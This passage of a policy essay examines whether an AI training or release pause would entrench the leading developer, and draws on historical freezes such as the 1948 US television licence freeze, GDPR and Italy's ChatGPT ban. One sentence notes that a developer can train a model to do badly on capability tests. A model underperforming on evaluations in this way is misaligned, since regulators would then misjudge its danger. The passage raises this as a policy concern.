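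Belrose expects a pause to push development into countries with looser rules, which would make this worse. Staff and investors can move more easily than data centres, but a country that took them in would still need chips. The illustration assumes that $\lambda$ stays constant when the leader pauses. If a pause sent a few hundred experts from the leader's laboratories to a follower's, $\lambda$ would rise and the lead would shrink faster.

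Amodei proposes that American developers slow down while export controls hold China back. This could preserve the American lead, but it makes an agreement with China harder to reach. China has less reason to slow down if it expects the United States to restrict its access to chips whether or not it cooperates.

The terms that would suit each side also conflict. A treaty that froze everyone at their current level would keep China seven months behind for as long as it lasted, and China has little reason to sign that. A common ceiling at the level of the best American model would let China catch up before stopping. China would find this much easier to accept, but American politicians who see the lead as a matter of national security would find it much harder. A treaty that avoids lock-in therefore requires the leader to be willing to give up its lead, presumably because it fears the technology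 more than an equal rival.

Cheating produces the same two patterns in secret. The gap shrinks if the follower secretly keeps training while the leader stops, and it grows for as long as the deception lasts if the leader does so while the follower stops. In the second case, the follower may not find out until the pause ends. Both sides have reason to insist on inspections, and the follower has more to lose if the leader hides its best models.

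A training pause in America and China would change little at first for most countries, because they have no frontier developer to stop. But if a release restriction forced American companies to withdraw a model from foreign customers, as Anthropic did under export controls, a hospital in Brazil that relied on it would have to find another supplier. Chinese open-weight models would be an obvious choice, because nobody can withdraw them once the hospital has downloaded them.

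### Ways to keep a pause from creating lock-in

A sunset date ends a rule automatically unless lawmakers renew it. This addresses the old worry that politicians would extend a pause indefinitely. In the illustration, it also frees the follower from a cap that would otherwise keep it three months behind permanently. But the rule can expire while the danger remains. Every company also knows in advance when to have its chips ready, which encourages a burst of development at the restart.

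Lawmakers could instead make the exemption expire. The leader's existing model would have, say, six months to meet the standard for new models, and would have to come off the market if it failed. This would end the leader's privilege while keeping the rule. The burden would fall on people who use the model, such as the accountants who draft their letters with it, because the pause would now restrict what they can use.

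A capability threshold set at the level of the best existing model avoids lock-in without any exemption, because followers can still reach that level and nobody has a model above it. Several more companies will then soon have models at that level, which is a drawback if that level is already dangerous.

The threshold is also hard to measure. Training computation is easy to count, but a limit based on it goes out of date as algorithms improve. A limit based on GPT-4's computation, for example, would have let through the stronger Kimi K2.5. Tests of ability track the danger better, but a developer can train a model to do badly on them, and regulators would have to keep replacing them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A threshold that only a legislature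 can change would probably lag behind current models.

Access duties would require the leader to share something with followers. The strongest version would make the leader license its best model to rivals on fair terms. This would raise $\lambda$ directly, but it would defeat the purpose of the pause if the pause exists because that model is dangerous. Requiring the leader to share safety research, test results and filters against misuse makes more sense. This would lower compliance costs for small developers, and those costs are the most common reason that a rule that applies to everyone favours large ones.

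A related duty would cover the leader's own use of its models. If a model is too risky to release to customers, the company could also have to stop using it for anything but safety research. Amodei's waiting period does this for 60 to 90 days. Extending the wait until the model's release would stop the leader from using unreleased models to increase its lead. It would also give companies a reason to release models too soon, so the regulator would have to control release as well. Someone inside the company would have to check compliance, which makes Karpf's questions about who pays the evaluators very important.

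Shared computing power would help followers restart after a pause. In the earlier example, the follower leaves a six-month freeze with $600 million and needs $3 billion for its next training run. If computing were the whole cost and a public facility supplied half of it, the follower would need $900 million more, or nine months of income instead of 24. The facility wouldn't help during a freeze on everyone, and it would speed up the race afterwards, so it fits a short pause better than a plan to slow the field for years. CSET still gives a reason to want it, which is that competition guards against the same flaw hitting everyone at once, as can happen if the whole country relies on one or two developers' models.

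To guard against the cartel Sacks worries about, the law should limit what companies may agree on. The safest arrangement is for a government to set the pace and for companies to obey, so that they don't need to negotiate with each other. If they do have to negotiate, lawmakers could allow published, fixed-term agreements on named safety matters, such as how long to test a model before using it. Agreements on prices, customers and wages would stay illegal. A regulator could then watch the prices of existing models, which normally fall fast. A pause in training gives companies no reason to stop undercutting each other on models they have already built, so if prices stopped falling soon after the companies began to coordinate, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

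## What earlier freezes and entry rules did to competition

The example of a follower six months behind uses invented numbers. No AI pause has lasted long enough to provide real ones, but governments and scientists have halted or restricted other technologies, and there are good records of who gained in some of those cases.

### American television, 1948 to 1952

On 30 September 1948, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped processing applications for new television stations while it looked for a solution to several problems. Channels were scarce, stations were interfering with one another, and engineers still disagreed about whether colour was ready. More than 700 applications were waiting and people expected a delay of about six months, according to Broadcast Pioneers of Colorado's *The TV Freeze*, but the freeze lasted three and a half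 years.

Existing stations stayed on the air, and companies that already held permits could finish building, so the number of stations still rose from 50 at the end of 1948 to 108 by the spring of 1952. But cities where nobody held a permit had to wait, and Time's *TV Thaw* reported that half the country had no television when the freeze ended.

Four national networks were competing for these stations. In *Television Network Development*, Long counts 28 stations affiliated with CBS at the end of 1948, 24 with NBC, 20 with ABC and 14 with DuMont. These add up to more than 50 because most stations took programmes from several networks. Many station owners also ran radio stations tied to CBS or NBC, so they probably chose those networks' programmes more often.

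The FCC's solution made it harder for ABC and DuMont to catch up. In 1949 the agency proposed adding ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels and mixing them with the existing very-high-frequency (VHF) channels in the same cities. Almost no television set could receive UHF, and UHF signals didn't reach as far. Long explains that few large cities would have four VHF stations, so ABC and DuMont would lack good outlets in the markets that advertisers cared about most.

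The length of the freeze probably made this worse. Factories produced over a million television sets in 1948, and Americans kept buying more for the next three years. By the time UHF stations could open, millions of households owned sets that couldn't receive them. Manufacturers didn't have to include UHF tuning until 1964.

By 1953, CBS and NBC each had more than 40 stations that gave their programmes priority, compared with 14 for ABC and seven for DuMont. DuMont made its last national broadcast in 1956.

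The freeze wasn't DuMont's only problem. It had no radio network to supply stars, profits and loyal stations. The film studio Paramount, which owned part of DuMont, had two stations of its own. The FCC counted these towards DuMont's limit of five, so DuMont couldn't add to the three it had. The telephone company AT&T ran the lines that carried live programmes between cities. In 1950 it allotted NBC and CBS more than 100 hours of evening time each, and DuMont 37.

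The freeze even helped DuMont in one city, Pittsburgh, then the country's sixth-largest market. DuMont owned the only commercial VHF station there and used access to it to bargain for its programmes to be shown elsewhere.

ABC is the best comparison, because it faced the same freeze and shortage of channels. It was close to bankruptcy in 1951 but survived by merging with a cinema chain that had money to invest. So a follower could survive the freeze, though one without outside money was in serious trouble.

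Hyman Goldin of the FCC said in 1960 that DuMont would have survived if the top markets had had four VHF stations. That puts more of the blame on the channel plan than on the freeze. New stations opened quickly where channels were available. Denver had no television until July 1952, when its first station went on the air a week after getting its licence. Three more followed within two years.

An AI pause would resemble this freeze most closely if it kept new companies from offering any model while existing models stayed on sale. Even then, the two would differ because one company's chatbot doesn't use up a channel that another needs. But customers would keep building habits and software around existing products during a release pause, and these, like the VHF-only television sets, would be an obstacle for newcomers afterwards.

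### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The television freeze was temporary, but under the US Clean Air Act, new power plants have faced stricter pollution limits than old ones since the 1970s. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) describes holding later entrants to tougher standards as a common American approach. Grandfathering is its most common form.

Exempting old plants from the rule gave owners a reason to keep them open, because the exemption was worth something only while the plant kept running. For coal boilers, the exemption raised the chance of surviving another year by an estimated 1.5 percentage points and added about 800 hours of operation a year. The lawyers and engineers who wrote the rule had expected pollution to fall as old plants closed and cleaner ones replaced them.

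The first figure looks small, but it could mean that boilers stay in use much longer. If 3% of boilers would otherwise close each year, a boiler would last another 33 years on average. Cutting the closure rate to 1.5% would double that to 67 years.

The exempt boilers would have emitted about a third less under the stricter limits. They retired later, ran more and operated less cleanly, and the resulting damage from sulphur dioxide alone was estimated at up to $65 billion a year.

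These estimates are good evidence that exemptions keep old equipment in use, but they don't show that any company gained an advantage over its rivals. A power company could own an exempt plant and want to build a new one, and most American power companies in the 1970s had a local monopoly. AI developers compete much more directly, so an exemption for existing models could shift sales between companies as well as keep old models in service. If newer models were safer, the exemption would also keep people using less safe ones.

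Politicians might still grant the exemption, because existing plants have owners and workers who vote and unbuilt factories don't. A start-up that hasn't trained its first model is in much the same position as an unbuilt factory.

### A privacy law without exemptions for incumbents

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies collect and use personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after its passage, and has no end date. Both established and new companies must comply if they serve people in the EU. The law made it more expensive to enter a market but didn't forbid anyone to do so.

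Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, posing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. A week after the law took effect, sites used an average of 12.4 suppliers, down about 15% from 14.5.

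They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

The index is 10,000 if one company has the whole market and close to zero if thousands share it equally. In that first week it rose 17% for all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising, from 348 to 436.

Such an increase can happen even if the leader wins no customers. Suppose four suppliers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for an index of 3,000. If websites drop the smallest supplier and change nothing else, the other three shares rise to 44%, 33% and 22%, and the index rises to about 3,580.

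Websites strongly preferred to keep the leading suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. In social media, sites facing the same choice kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so the websites seem to have made the choice, not their visitors. The sites may have thought the big suppliers had better products or carried less legal risk.

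By the end of 2018 the overall index had returned to its old level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to add suppliers again. Regulators watched advertising most closely, which fits that explanation. But the number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting loss. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to check for one.

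A larger study had similar results. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that concentration rose while most suppliers lost market share. Websites with audiences outside the EU also cut their connections to suppliers, even though the law didn't apply to them.

The damage to newcomers was clearer in phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%.

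The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so users lost good apps as well as bad ones. Developers can't reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a higher cost of entry stops future hits along with failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32%, before counting any gain in privacy.

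In a survey of 650 German developers by the same researchers, 85% complained of administrative burdens. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

The law applied to existing apps too, but it was still harder on new ones. Suppose an app costs $9,000 to develop and earns $10,000, and the law then adds $1,500 to the cost and takes $500 off the revenue. Nobody would develop the app, because it would cost $10,500 and earn $9,500. But a developer who had already spent the $9,000 would pay another $1,500 to keep the $9,500. Compulsory tests for AI models could have the same effect, because a company with a finished model has already paid most of the total cost.

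The law covered almost every app, so Janßen and colleagues had to rely mainly on comparisons over time. Their estimates could therefore include the effects of anything else that changed in the Play Store in mid-2018. Their figures on entry and exit also don't show whether the biggest app makers gained.

### Two halts to research

Scientists in 1974 and the American government in 2014 stopped some kinds of research outright, which is closer to a training pause.

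In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium was voluntary and applied to everyone, including the scientists who proposed it. It ended after researchers agreed on safety precautions at a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975.

No laboratory seems to have gained a lasting lead from the seven-month moratorium. Genentech, the best-known early company in the field, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium ended. One of its founders, Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique before the pause. His early expertise did help later, but it surely would have helped without the pause too.

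In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It lifted the halt in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. The halt did not cover privately funded work, and the National Institutes of Health let 10 of the 21 affected projects resume early. The first two influenza projects approved under the new review came from laboratories that had led this research before 2014. That could be a sign of entrenchment, though very few laboratories did such work.

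We can learn little from either halt about competition for customers. A biologist may lose a publication by delaying an experiment, but an AI developer may lose sales and investors if it delays a training run, so it has a stronger reason to cheat or to lobby for an exemption.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT did involve generative AI, but it restricted use. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI announced on 28 April that ChatGPT was available again after the company had met the authority's conditions. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled that decision in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

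The first study of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), appeared while the ban was still in force. It used the public activity of more than 8,000 GitHub users to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, from roughly 2.4%, and then recovered. Their total activity didn't change. The study found no effect on programmers who listed no organisation.

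Kreitmeir and Raschky thought people had spent those two days finding ways round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make an Italian user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Over the week, use of the harder-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9%.

A year later the two economists replaced this paper with a bigger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. The earlier headline result disappeared, and they found no significant overall effect on output. People with newer accounts, whom they treat as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed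 changes. However, the chance that a user closed an issue, such as a reported bug, on a given day fell by about a third.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have given beginners code with errors they couldn't spot, or may have distracted them. Today's models are far better at programming, so a ban now could easily have the opposite effect on beginners. The ban was a weak test of losing access to AI, because GitHub's own coding assistant stayed available, anyone could get round the block, and the study covers only the ban's first four working days.

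Share prices during the ban hint at its effect on competition. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares of the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Newer firms did 6.8% worse than established ones, and small firms 7.1% worse than large ones. The researchers concluded that generative AI helps small, new firms compete with big ones. If so, banning its use would protect incumbents.

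A month of lost profit could not explain losses this large. A firm worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors may have feared much longer restrictions, or something else may have hurt these shares. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues), focuses on financial analysts. During the ban, analysts in Italy used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms.

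### Exemptions, duration and fixed costs

| Case | What the rule did | Who was exempt | How long it lasted | Leaders and newcomers | Closest AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television licences | Stopped new applications | Existing stations and permit holders | 3½ years | Leaders stayed ahead, and one of two followers failed | Release pause with existing models on sale |
| Clean Air Act | Set stricter limits for new plants | Existing plants | Since the 1970s | Old plants ran longer, with unclear effects on rival companies | Grandfathering |
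| GDPR | Raised costs for all | No one serving people in the EU | Since 2018 | Leaders gained share, mostly briefly, and far fewer new apps appeared | Compulsory tests and audits |
| Recombinant DNA | Stopped some experiments | Nobody | 7 months | No sign of entrenchment | Training pause for everyone |
| Gain-of-function research | Stopped federal funding | Private work and ten projects | 3 years | Earlier leaders won the first approvals | Training pause with exceptions |
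| Italy's ban | Blocked ChatGPT | Other AI tools | 4 weeks | Shares of small and new firms fell most | Use restriction |

Incumbents gained most clearly from the television freeze and, if old power plants count as incumbents, the pollution rules. Both exempted what already existed and lasted for years, so it's impossible to tell from these two cases whether the exemption or the duration mattered more.

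The GDPR has lasted without exempting incumbents, so it shows how a lasting rule affects competition without an exemption. Concentration rose among web suppliers, but most of the increase was gone within seven months. In the app market, entry fell by almost half. The fixed costs of compliance can therefore keep newcomers out even if no rule favours incumbents, and an index of market shares may barely show this effect.

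The planned length of a freeze is a poor guide to its actual length. The television freeze lasted seven times as long as people expected. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

Six cases are a very small sample, and nobody picked them at random. The television freeze is well known partly because DuMont failed, and historians would have had much less to write about a freeze that didn't harm competition. The recombinant DNA moratorium has the opposite problem, since people usually cite it as a pause that worked.

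The cases also provide almost no evidence about a pause that stops the leader and lets everyone else catch up. Italy's ban comes closest, because it blocked the most popular chatbot and left rival tools available. But it ended after four weeks, and none of these studies measured whether the rivals gained users.
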